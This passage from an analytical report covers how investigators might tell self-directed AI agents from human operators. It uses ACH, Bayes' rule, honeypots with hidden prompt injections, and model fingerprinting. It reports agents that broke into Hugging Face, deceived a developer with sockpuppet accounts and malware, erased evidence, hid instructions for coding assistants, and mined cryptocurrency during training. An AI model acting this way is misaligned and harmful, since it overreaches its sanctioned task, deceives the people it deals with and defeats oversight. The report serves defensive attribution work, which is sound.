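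Analysts would probably give the same label to a self-directed AI that broke into a network, since they would see an agent choosing its own steps. The label would help defenders understand what they were dealing with, but not whether a person had sent the agent. An investigator who treated self-directed agents and agents sent by people as one type would have no reason to check which it was.

### Heuer's method for comparing explanations

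Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) to stop analysts from settling on the first explanation that seems to fit. He worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), he sets out eight steps:

1. List the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who see things differently. For the compound, these might be a smuggling network, a militia and a foreign intelligence service.
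2. List the important evidence and arguments for and against each one, including anything that should be there but isn't.
3. Make a matrix with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. Take one item of evidence at a time and mark whether it is consistent with each explanation.
4. Revise the matrix. Add or reword explanations, and remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them.
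5. Draw a tentative conclusion by trying to disprove explanations. The likeliest is usually the one with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most in its favor.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few items, and what would follow if those items were mistaken or planted.
7. Report how likely all the explanations are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future observations would change the conclusion.

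Heuer calls evidence "diagnostic" if it helps to distinguish between explanations. In his example, a doctor can infer from a fever that a patient is ill, but the fever hardly helps to determine which illness it is. The foreign client's prompt payments likewise hardly help to identify the client, because smugglers, spies and charities all pay their landlords.

Analysts will consider an AI only if someone lists it as a suspect. If nobody does, the matrix will still rank one of the listed suspects highest, and the remaining work may make that result look better tested than it is.

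Listing an AI creates a different problem, because an AI that might want anything, write in any language and hire anyone is consistent with nearly every item of evidence. It could therefore rank above a smuggling network that fits most of the facts but not all of them. A sufficiently secretive intelligence service has the same advantage. Analysts can reduce this advantage by specifying beforehand what they would not expect from an AI employer. If they decide that an AI could never meet a contractor in person, a credible account of such a meeting counts against it, unless the AI also hired the person who met the contractor.

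### Does the method help?

Experiments have mostly been discouraging. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, studied 50 intelligence analysts, some of whom had just learned ACH. The others, from the same cohort, had no ACH training and could work as they liked. The analysts judged how likely it was that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes, and the researchers could calculate the right answers from the information provided. The ACH group was better at assessing which information was useful, but its probabilities were slightly less accurate than the control group's and broke the rules of probability more often, for example by not adding up to 100 percent.

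*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) examined how the analysts in this experiment reached their answers. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and the evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed. The trained analysts were also less likely than the others to use base rates, in this case how common each tribe was. Both papers draw on the same 50 people, so they should count as one experiment.

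Other researchers have reached similar results with different tasks. *The Efficacy of ACH in Mitigating Serial Position Effects and Confirmation Bias in an Intelligence Analysis Scenario* (Whitesmith, 2019) found that the method reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis* (Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin, 2020) compared ACH with a procedure that took people through a probability calculation step by step, and found that neither made their judgments more accurate.

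*Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021) tested whether ACH could correct an expected bias toward guilt. Participants in both groups preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and those told to use ACH did not apply it properly. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) tested the matrix layout separately and examined whether intelligence analysts are as prone to confirmation bias as their reputation suggests. The standard layout did not reduce bias, and most of the analysts showed none to begin with.

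*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008) did find that ACH reduced confirmation bias, but only among participants with no professional experience of analysis. The poor results may also be partly due to how badly people followed the instructions. In the 2018 experiment, Mandel and his coauthors reduced error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to make them coherent and then averaging them across analysts. Monitors could do the same with independent estimates from several people.

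The tribe experiment gave the analysts a complete list of possible answers, so it could test only how well they chose from it. It did not test whether ACH helps investigators think of a suspect who is missing from the list, which is more important when the actor is unfamiliar. The finding about base rates is also troubling here, because base rates matter most when a suspect is rare.

### What evidence can and cannot change

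Bayes' rule specifies how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. Its odds form is the most convenient for comparing two suspects, A and B, after finding evidence E:

P(A | E) / P(B | E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after the investigator has considered the evidence. It equals the odds before considering the evidence multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if A were responsible divided by its probability if B were.

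Suppose an investigator thinks a smuggling network is 1,000 times as likely as a self-directed AI to have leased the compound. She then finds evidence that is 50 times as likely if the client is an AI as it is if the client is a smuggling network. Smuggling is still 20 times as likely as the AI. A second, independent finding of the same strength would make the AI 2.5 times as likely as smuggling. If two drivers tell her the same thing because one broker told them both, she has only one finding.

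An investigator who starts by giving the AI a probability of zero can never raise it by this rule, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even if the client sent her a signed confession and the software's source code, she would have to conclude that a smuggler had forged them. Leaving the AI off the list has the same effect. The statistician Dennis Lindley named the advice against such zeros Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's appeal to the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. The probability can be very small, but zero would be hard to defend because AI agents took unauthorized actions online in 2026.

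Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the odds. The client in the collapsed state pays on time, insists on encrypted messages and declines to meet anyone. A careful smuggler or a foreign intelligence service might do the same. Monitors could hear the same story from 50 contractors and be no closer to knowing who the client was, even though 50 matching interviews would look like a strong case.

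The rule's results are only as reliable as the numbers put into it. Analysts can estimate from past cases how often a known state group behaves in a certain way. Nobody has such a record for self-directed AI employers, so their likelihoods would be informed guesses at best. Writing these guesses down would at least let colleagues see where they disagree.

### The trouble with "none of the above"

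Scientists often argue by elimination. They consider several theories, rule out all but one and accept the one that is left. This works only if the true theory was among the candidates. In *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), the philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that it often wasn't, because scientists repeatedly failed to think of alternatives that fitted the evidence just as well and that their successors later accepted.

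One of his cases is Charles Darwin's theory of heredity. Darwin proposed that every part of the body gives off tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He assumed that something in the parent's body had to produce the matching feature in the child. He did not seriously consider that parent and child might share the feature because both had developed from the same hereditary material, although no experiment had ruled this out.

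Stanford's critics reply that far more people are searching for alternatives in present-day science, and that past failures of imagination don't show that a particular theory has an undiscovered rival. His argument is also about fundamental theories of nature. A detective can usually be more confident of knowing all the likely suspects, because radically new kinds of burglar don't appear. This defense of elimination is weaker when a new kind of suspect may be appearing.

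The obvious precaution is to add "none of the above" to the list. Philosophers call this entry the catch-all hypothesis. It reserves some probability for explanations that nobody has thought of, but it is hard to test. To update it, analysts need to know how likely the evidence would be if every listed explanation were false. If C is the catch-all and C₁, C₂ and so on are the explanations it contains, that likelihood is a weighted average:

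P(E | C) = P(E | C₁) × P(C₁ | C) + P(E | C₂) × P(C₂ | C) + …

Analysts can't calculate how likely the evidence would be under an explanation missing from their list, because they don't know what that explanation is. They have to guess, and the result depends on their guess. Suppose they give "none of the above" a 5 percent probability before considering the evidence, and the evidence would turn up in only 1 percent of cases under any listed explanation. If they guess that it would turn up in 10 percent of cases under "none of the above," the probability of "none of the above" rises to 34 percent. If they guess 1 percent, it stays at 5 percent.

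The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed in 1990 that scientists compare specific theories only with each other, because the catch-all then drops out of the calculation. The odds form of Bayes' rule allows this. Investigators who do this can find out which listed suspect is most likely to be responsible, but not how likely that is.

People also tend to give the catch-all category too little weight. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, asked people to estimate how often various problems prevent a car from starting. Those who saw a full list attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a list missing several major causes. Judging by the first group's answers, this group should have attributed about 47 percent to "all other problems", but it attributed only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics made the same kind of mistake. An investigator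 working from Microsoft's or ACLED's categories could similarly underestimate whatever those categories omit.

Researchers have described in some detail what a self-directed AI could do, so it is no longer an unconceived alternative. Monitors can take it out of the catch-all "none of the above" and list it separately, with a small probability and definite expectations about the evidence. They would still need the catch-all for everything else.

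### Why the familiar guess is usually right

The case for suspecting people first is very strong. Microsoft says it has tracked 60 nation-state actors, 50 ransomware groups and hundreds of other attackers. Even where AI is involved, investigators keep finding people who use it. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) draws on a year of investigations at Anthropic into how attackers have used AI. A person also picked JADEPUFFER's target.

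The absence of a known culprit is also normal. Small Wars Journal's *Claimed or Unclaimed* (2026) reports that groups claimed only about 8 to 13 percent of terrorist attacks each year from 2018 to 2022. The share rose in 2023 and 2024, largely because of the Hamas attacks of October 7, 2023, and the regional fighting that followed. Al-Shabaab, which is fighting to control Somalia, claims 37.9 percent of its attacks. Groups may keep quiet to avoid retaliation, and states often press the militias they sponsor not to claim attacks. Monitors should therefore expect many human actors to stay silent, so silence is only weak evidence of a new kind of actor.

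Even a good test for AI involvement would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose monitors are following 10,000 activity clusters, and self-directed AI systems are behind five of them. A test that correctly flags 90 percent of the AI clusters and wrongly flags 2 percent of the others would produce about 200 false alarms and four or five correct flags. These figures are invented, but few attribution methods are likely to do as well.

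| | Self-directed AI | Anyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 4.5 | 199.9 | 204.4 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,795.1 | 9,795.6 |
| Total | 5 | 9,995 | 10,000 |

The test wrongly flags about 200 clusters and correctly flags 4.5, so only about 2 percent of its flags are right. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in odds form. The odds start at about 1 to 2,000 and rise to about 1 to 44 after a flag, because a flag is 45 times as likely for an AI cluster (90 percent divided by 2 percent). An analyst who ignored the test and always blamed people would be wrong five times in 10,000, compared with about 200 times for one who believed every flag.

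The result depends heavily on how common AI clusters are. With 50 of them instead of five, about 18 percent of the flags would be right. Nobody knows the real number, and existing records are a poor guide because a database with no category for AI will never show any AI cases. Unsolved cases add to the uncertainty. *Studying Terrorism Empirically* (Safer-Lichtenstein, Lafree and Loughran, 2017) found that in data on American extremists, estimates of basic probabilities could vary dramatically with the amount of missing information. Nearly all the culprits identified so far were human, but they come only from cases that investigators solved with methods designed to find humans.

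A false-alarm rate this high is a much stronger reason not to announce that an AI was responsible than it is to stop investigating. If monitors run a second test on the 204 flagged clusters, and it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about four AI clusters and four others will remain, so half the remaining flags will be correct. A third such test would raise that share to about 98 percent.

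It is difficult to make the two tests independent, because a criminal who has automated all his correspondence might trigger both for the same reason. If half of the first test's false alarms also triggered the second, about 100 would remain, and only 4 percent of the flags would be right. The second test should therefore use a different kind of evidence, such as payments if the first examined the client's messages.

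Whether this is worth doing depends on the cost of checking and the harm a missed case could do. Monitors would have to check about 50 flagged clusters for each AI cluster that passed both tests. At $2,000 a check, that comes to roughly $100,000 per case found, not counting the cost of examining the few false alarms that also passed. That may be too much to spend on a run of odd purchases that harms nobody. It would be a small amount to spend on finding an AI system that was gaining money, equipment and employees and that nobody knew to stop.

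## Telling a machine operator from a human one

Any test for an AI has to look for traces that an AI leaves and other operators don't. After a break-in, investigators usually choose between three kinds of operator. A script follows steps someone wrote in advance, and when something unexpected happens, it fails or falls back on a prepared alternative. A person can respond to surprises but needs time to read, think and type. An AI agent also responds to surprises, often within a second or two, so its adaptability helps distinguish it from a script and its speed helps distinguish it from a person. Someone who pastes in commands from a chatbot falls between a person and an agent, because an AI composes the steps and a person carries them out.

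Investigators often lack the evidence to make these distinctions. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that AI assistance is invisible in the data from many incidents. In one unusual case, the security firm could examine a device that still held the attackers' development framework, but most investigators have only evidence of what the attacker did to the victim's machines.

### Four signs in 113 seconds

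*AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) describes an intrusion that Sysdig recorded on May 10, 2026. The intruder broke into a server running marimo, a program for writing and running code in a browser, and found cloud credentials there. The intruder used these to fetch a login key, enter a second machine and copy an internal database. Clark says it is the first intrusion Sysdig's researchers have captured that was driven by an AI agent. His evidence for an agent is eight sessions on the second machine, which took 113 seconds from start to finish.

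He takes it for granted that the attack was automated, since good scripts are also fast and run many things at once. What he wants to know is whether someone wrote the commands beforehand or an AI composed them during the session. He finds four signs that an AI did:

- **An improvised guess about the target.** Nothing on the machine identified the application that used the database. The intruder nevertheless requested six tables by name, and the list resembled the layout of Langflow, the application builder from the JADEPUFFER case. One of the six, a table of credentials, doesn't exist in any released version of Langflow. Clark argues that nobody would put such a request in a prepared script, but that a language model might guess the name from its general knowledge of similar programs.
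- **A planning remark among the commands.** It was in Chinese and means "See what else we can do."
- **Output shaped for a machine reader.** The commands put dividers between results, capped their length and discarded error messages. They also turned off the feature that shows long output one screen at a time. A person at a keyboard can see where one result ends, but a language model receives everything as a single block of text and can take in only a limited amount.
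- **Values carried over from earlier results.** The intruder read a password in a file and used it to open the database. In the cloud account, the intruder listed the stored secrets and picked one about 20 seconds later.

Each sign has other possible causes:

| Sign | How a script could produce it | How a person could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about the target | Its author wrote it for a similar application | By reading the database's own list of tables |
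| Planning remark | Its author left a note in it | By typing or pasting a note |
| Output for a machine reader | Its author wanted another program to process the results | By pasting commands from a chatbot |
| Values carried over | It contains code that extracts them | By reading and copying them |

The guess is weaker evidence than Clark suggests. Eight seconds before requesting the credentials table, the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables. If the credentials table was on that list, the intruder could have read its name there. The request would then be another example of a carried-over value, though a fixed script would still be an unlikely explanation.

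Timing matters a great deal, because a person with enough time could produce all four signs. Clark's figures don't fit together well. He describes a "sub-second" tempo but also says the intruder sent one block of commands every 10 seconds, which is long enough for a person to paste in a block written by a chatbot. He puts the whole attack at under an hour, but his timeline covers 69 minutes. He also argues that nobody could type from six internet addresses at that speed. However, the intruder was using a Cloudflare service that automatically spreads requests across many addresses, so the number of addresses is weak evidence of who was typing.

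Clark concedes that well-made human scripts can contain any one of the formatting habits, and he relies on them appearing together. This is a good argument against a human-written script but a weaker one against a person using a chatbot, because a chatbot would tend to format the output, guess at names and add remarks in the same session. Investigators who multiplied the four likelihood ratios as if the signs were independent would be too confident. The evidence makes it very likely that an AI composed the commands and fairly likely that an agent also ran them. It covers only the later part of the attack, and 48 minutes passed between the end of the marimo session and the first use of the stolen credentials, so a person may have been involved earlier.

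The Chinese remark would once have been a clue to the attacker's nationality, like the Chinese keyboard layouts in Mandiant's report on APT1. It may still mean that a Chinese speaker instructed the agent. But it could come from a model trained on a lot of Chinese text, and anyone can download such a model. The attacker could also have planted the remark.

Clark expects agents to leave different traces on every target because they adapt to what they find. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) found consistent behavior across 2,400 AI attack sessions on a decoy industrial control system. Every agent began by reading from the system, starting with the lowest-numbered registers (the slots that hold a machine's settings). When the agents began changing settings, about nine in ten of their commands wrote 65,535, the largest number a register can hold. This is compatible with Clark's expectation, which concerns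 different targets, because all 2,400 sessions came from one test team attacking the same decoy. Analysts might therefore be able to group an agent's attacks on similar systems but still fail to connect them to its other activities.

Sysdig's analysis also lacks a comparison group. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), which tries to tell AI web agents apart by their traffic, also recorded people and three ordinary web crawlers under the same instructions. A similar experiment with break-ins would show how often skilled people leave Clark's four signs.

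### Mistakes that people rarely make

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) gives a different list of indicators of an AI-driven attack: parallel execution, hallucinated material in the logs, repeated actions, and attack paths that a person would not take. The Alliance, an industry body, compiled the list after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

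Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a reposted news article on the post-mortem, reports that the agents repeated steps that had already succeeded, perhaps because parallel copies failed to coordinate or because an agent lost track of earlier results. It also reports that they encrypted files and left the keys behind, filled activity logs with thousands of lines of incoherent text, and followed highly sophisticated attacks with malformed or pointless commands.

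Human operators could also produce some of these signs. Two intruders who share access might repeat each other's work, and a novice with borrowed tools can seem skilled one minute and confused the next. Thousands of lines of incoherent text are much harder to attribute to a person. But most of these signs come from a machine working badly, so they will probably become rarer as models improve.

The list is also hard to reconcile with Sysdig's. Clark infers an AI from tidy, efficient commands, while the Alliance infers one from mess and repetition. Both may be right about their own case, but an investigator who accepts either pattern as a sign of AI could find such signs in almost any intrusion.

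Agents can also mislead investigators without anyone intending it. Rob Lee, who co-wrote the post-mortem, writes on the website of the training organization SANS that this kind of attacker "leaves behind evidence it partly invented." Hugging Face's team had to review more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents left behind code from the test they were trying to pass, and the team could not distinguish it from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence. Misleading code in Olympic Destroyer was a good reason to look for someone who had planted it, but when the operator might be an AI agent, investigators also have to consider that such code was left without any intent to deceive.

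### Decoys for AI agents

Defenders can also set a test that an agent, a script and a person would each respond to differently. A honeypot is a decoy computer with no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to use it is suspect. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, describe one that the non-profit Palisade Research built to detect AI agents. It looks like a poorly protected server, but the text it displays contains hidden instructions for a language model. An ordinary script ignores them because it can't understand them. A person can follow them but needs several seconds to read and respond. The researchers count an attacker as a potential AI agent if it follows the instructions, and as a confirmed one if it also responds quickly enough.

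Reworr and Volkov set their response-time threshold from tests on their own agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and typically replied within 1.7 seconds. Speed alone could not identify an AI agent, because ordinary bots replied even faster, in 0.67 seconds on average. One visitor to the honeypot followed the hidden instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov think it was probably a person.

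Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* recorded 8,130,731 attempts and eight potential agents in its first three months or so. By December 2025, its dashboard showed 16,629,593 attempts, 14 potential agents and three confirmed ones. By early 2026, the number of attempts had passed 21 million but the agent counts had not changed, according to Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

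The honeypot detected three agents in 21 million attempts, which suggests that AI attackers were rare, at least among those scanning the internet for weak servers. It would not have detected an agent that chose its targets carefully. It may also have become less sensitive, because developers now train models to resist hidden instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) reports that planting such instructions is generally unreliable against leading models such as Claude Opus 5 and alerts the attacker to the trap. The lack of new detections since December 2025 might mean that no agents came, or that the ones that did ignored the hidden instructions.

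*Say Shibboleth* describes a different kind of trap, named after the biblical password that revealed people's origins by their pronunciation. The trap offers something an attacker wants, such as a set of login keys, but first requires ordinary paperwork, such as a written explanation of a planned change. Software then compares short sequences of characters in the text with samples from known models to detect what Pasquini and colleagues call a model's "accent," its habits of wording and organization. The trap also prompts the model for its name. Combining the two kinds of evidence identified the right model out of 15 candidates about 90 percent of the time.

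The names alone were informative. Agents gave their true model's name at some point in 89 percent of runs, though they also gave a false one in 32 percent. In one run, an agent using Grok 4.6 identified itself 123 times under 69 different labels and gave its true name only once. When the researchers told six models to conceal their identity, the names became unreliable, but their writing still helped to identify them.

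Decoys can also detect an agent's harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. For example, a decoy can leave a request unanswered and measure how long the harness waits before giving up. Several such tests together correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92 percent of runs.

Investigators could use these results to identify which AI is attacking, but only once they know that an AI is involved. A person who pasted a chatbot's explanation into the form would submit text in the same style as an agent's. Even a perfect identification of the model would not reveal who was using it.

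### The student and the machine that lied

In July 2026, several people dealt with an AI agent that they knew only through its messages. The main account is the *Incident Report* (2026) by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. The institute had run a hacking challenge on simulated networks 122 times with agents based on seven models, giving them access to the open internet and switching off filters that normally block cyberattacks.

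In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the institute used in 43 runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 in a sustained effort between July 25 and 28.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains how the agent chose its target. It noticed that a software developer's email address used a domain it had seen in the records of its test environment. It wrongly concluded that infecting the developer's software would give it control of a computer in the challenge. It opened an account named miraholt31 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and proposed a change containing hidden malware to the developer's network scanning program, myNetwork.

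Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student in Texas, was looking for projects to contribute to so he could improve his résumé when he spotted the malware and posted a warning. Miraholt31 replied that the change was harmless. A second account, under the name of a German engineer, Lena Brandt, agreed, and Miraholt31 thanked Brandt for the "independent verification." The same agent controlled both accounts. It planned to wait a few minutes before posting as Brandt so that the support would look independent, according to a summary of its reasoning reproduced in Willison (2026).

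The agent also emailed developers under invented identities to persuade them to accept the change, and some of the emails carried malicious downloads. It planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant the developers might use. According to The Record, it rewrote the history of its code to remove the evidence and then described the malware as an accident. It left public messages for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

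The two accounts made Demir wonder whether he was accusing an innocent person. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with Anthropic's chatbot Claude and stood by his warning. The developer rejected the change. Digital Health Insights reports that the agent stopped trying to manipulate people only when it reached the limit on how much text it could process. The institute has found no evidence of real-world harm.

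Demir did not suspect an AI until the institute contacted him. He told Reuters that he thought it was a human "because it was clearly lying to me." Lying is no longer a good reason to conclude that an actor is human, though many people would make the same inference. Two accounts that support each other within minutes are a reason to suspect a single operator, but people have also run fake accounts like these for years. Demir's evidence was enough to establish that the code was malicious, but little in it showed that the author was a machine.

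The institute, by contrast, found out on July 28, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff could then read the agent's activity, and they stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They also had the agent's written reasoning. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that in this reasoning, the agent concluded GitHub was probably real. It still seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. Evaluators can miss things even with such records, and the institute is now scanning about 40,000 earlier runs for similar behavior that nobody noticed.

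Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba also had inside access, but they did not suspect their AI agent, ROME, at first. *Let It Flow* (2025), their technical report on the agent, describes the case. During training, the company's firewall flagged attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team treated this as a conventional security incident, such as a misconfiguration or an outside break-in, but the alerts kept recurring with no obvious pattern. The researchers then compared the times of the alerts with the training records and found that the agent had been using its tools at the same moments. Without those records, an outside intruder would still have been the most sensible explanation.

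### How three other accounts came to light

In *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026), the Linux news site LWN describes an agent that used the account of a volunteer on Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system. The agent posted unhelpful replies to bug reports and persuaded maintainers to accept questionable code into the Fedora installer. It also submitted changes to several related projects, some of which accepted them.

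Adam Williamson, who works on Fedora's quality assurance, exposed the agent in May 2026 by going through the account's history. It's FOSS reports that the agent had assigned large numbers of bugs to the volunteer, who didn't maintain any of the affected software. Each message might have passed as the work of an overconfident newcomer, but the pattern was easier to recognize because it made no sense for someone in that role.

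On May 27, Williamson wrote to the volunteer as if the volunteer were running the agent. The volunteer replied that someone had compromised his credentials and that he had nothing to do with it. Williamson had identified the operator as an AI agent but had not established who controlled it. GitHub now shows the agent's contributions under "ghost," its label for deleted accounts, so it may be impossible to reconstruct everything the agent did there.

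The GitHub account Kai Gritun came to light because it told a maintainer it was an AI. According to TechNadu's *AI Agent Targets OSS Maintainers with Autonomous Pull Requests, Bypassing Human Detection* (2026), the account opened on February 1, 2026, and proposed 103 changes to 95 projects within two weeks. Several important projects accepted its code. Gooding notes in *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects* that its GitHub profile did not disclose that it was an AI. But it emailed maintainers to look for paid work. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that it introduced itself to one of them, Nolan Lawson, a developer at the security firm Socket, as "an autonomous AI agent."

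Kai Gritun's output averages about seven proposals a day, which a diligent person with AI tools could match. The introduction is therefore much of the public evidence that Kai Gritun was an agent, but a person could have written that too, and someone selling AI services might well want to pose as an agent. The case also shows that an agent can look for paid work through ordinary emails, and that software projects will accept its work without knowing that an agent did it.

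In the same month, an account named crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Willison thought the text was clearly AI-generated, and noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji on the profile. These are a running joke among users of OpenClaw, a popular agent program whose mascot is a lobster. When the maintainer Scott Shambaugh rejected the change, the account published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. The emoji were a useful clue, as hacker slang once was, but only to people who knew the subculture they came from.

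### Can people tell from a conversation?

Controlled experiments suggest that most people can't reliably tell an AI from a person in a short written conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), participants exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the person 73 percent of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character, and 36 percent of the time when it didn't. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23 percent of the time.

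The difference between 73 and 36 percent shows how much the character a model plays affects whether people mistake it for a human. An experienced investigator might recognize a chatbot's default style but be fooled by the same model in another role. GPT-4.5 is also old by now, and newer models are probably harder to detect.

The experiment's participants knew that one of their two partners was an AI and were trying to identify it. A trader negotiating the rent on a compound in the collapsed state has no reason to wonder whether his client is one. But he deals with the client for months, which gives it far more chances to contradict itself or forget an agreement. He may also be working in a language that models write less well than English. The experiment used five-minute conversations among English speakers, so it can't show whether he would be more or less likely than its participants to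 recognize an AI.

People also mistake humans for machines. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, participants who talked to one partner at a time judged real people to be AI 33 percent of the time. If monitors asked contractors whether a client had seemed like a machine, the contractors would say yes about many human clients.

Moltbook led many people to attribute posts to AI agents without knowing whether humans had written them. The site, a social network on which only AI agents were supposed to post, opened in January 2026. Screenshots of agents apparently founding a religion or discussing how to escape human observation spread widely, and many readers took them as evidence of what AI agents do among themselves. In *Hacking Moltbook* (2026), the security firm Wiz reported that the site had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, so anyone could post as one by sending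 a simple request. The site advertised 1.5 million agents, but its database listed only about 17,000 human owners.

Some of the posts probably did come from AI models, but an outsider could not tell which. Readers believed AI agents had written the posts largely because of where they appeared. Investigators who have just heard about a rogue AI could make the same mistake of relying on context, as others did in 1998 when they suspected Iraq because a war seemed close.

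### With only messages and payments

With no break-in to examine, monitors in the collapsed state might obtain only the messages on a haulier's phone, his memory of some calls, and the dates and amounts of his payments. They would not have the kind of evidence about output formatting that Sysdig had, or anything that a honeypot or a test of the harness could reveal.

Monitors can learn very little from payments about the kind of operator. A transfer that arrives at exactly the same minute every Friday is probably automatic, but ordinary payroll software also sends transfers on a fixed schedule. If the same invoice is paid twice, an agent might have lost track of its earlier actions, as seems to have happened at Hugging Face, but it is equally possible that two clerks had not talked to each other.

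Messages are more useful, especially for ruling out a script. If a driver mentions that a bridge is closed and the client replans the delivery around it, the writer, human or machine, can understand new information and act on it. This replanning is the equivalent of Sysdig's carried-over values, but any competent human dispatcher would do it too.

Fast replies can be evidence that an operator is not a person. Most people take about five minutes to type 200 words, so if a client repeatedly answers unexpected questions with 200 relevant words after 10 seconds, nobody is typing them. A person could paste in a chatbot's answer that quickly once or twice, but would find it hard to keep up all day. Slow replies aren't evidence either way, since a poor connection can delay messages from a person or a machine.

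Simultaneous conversations are probably the best evidence of this kind. Suppose 12 contractors in different towns let monitors copy their messages, and the copies show that the same client often gave all 12 detailed and different answers within two minutes, in three languages and at every hour of the day. Neither one person working unaided nor an ordinary script could do this. The remaining explanations would be an AI agent, an office with several staff, or a person who lets an AI handle most of the correspondence. Monitors would first have to establish that the 12 contractors have the same client, since the messages on any one phone would show only a prompt and polite employer.

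Monitors might be able to tell from a message's text which model wrote it. Pasquini and colleagues worked with free-text explanations that their decoys required, and instructions to a haulage firm are also free text. Monitors could compare such text with samples from known models, although short messages and translation would make a match less reliable. But a match would only show that an AI wrote the words. Smugglers, charities and intelligence services can all use a chatbot to write to people in a language they don't speak, and as more of them do, AI-written text will become weaker evidence of who is running the operation.

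Monitors could try to get better evidence by asking a contractor to put unexpected questions to the client or to request long written instructions for a job. This would work like the paperwork in *Say Shibboleth*, and haulage firms ask for such things anyway. But it would also make the contractor an informant against an unidentified employer. If the employer turned out to be a militia, the contractor could be in serious danger, so monitors should start with the messages he already has.

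## Deciding whether a person directs the machine

Even strong evidence that an AI agent carried out an attack does not show who, if anyone, directed it. A criminal can give an agent a target and leave it to work alone, and the victim will see much the same commands as if the agent had chosen the target itself. The difference lies in the agent's instructions, which normally stay on the computers of whoever runs the model. Outside researchers read the instructions after the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026, so the case can be used to check how much a victim can work out without them.

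### An AI attacker from an unknown source

Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on July 13 and disclosed the attack three days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, based on thousands of recorded events. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know which model the agents used, but said it could be either a jailbroken hosted model (one tricked into ignoring its safety rules) or an unrestricted open-weight model. A hosted model runs on computers that its provider controls, and customers reach it over the internet. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware.

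Both possibilities assume that an attacker had got hold of a model, and both were wrong. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model that the company was testing on its own systems. Good evidence against a jailbroken hosted model would have given Hugging Face reason to become more confident in the other wrong answer.

Hugging Face had also noticed that the attacker's software seemed to be built on a harness for security research. That was a clue to what had happened, but a criminal could have adapted the same kind of software. Shortly before OpenAI came forward, Axios reported in *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack. Axios also warned of future agent systems built by state hackers and cybercriminals.

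In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Investigators who traced such an attack to a company in Beijing would probably have suspected the Chinese government, and they would have found little evidence to the contrary in the victim's own logs.

### How OpenAI found out

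On July 21, five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI's later technical report explains how its staff made the connection:

- **July 17:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.
- **July 19:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff linked it to agents taking a test called ExploitGym but saw no connection to Hugging Face.
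- **July 20:** Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted the company. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the intrusion. Its own investigation had also turned up the same outside account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI server.

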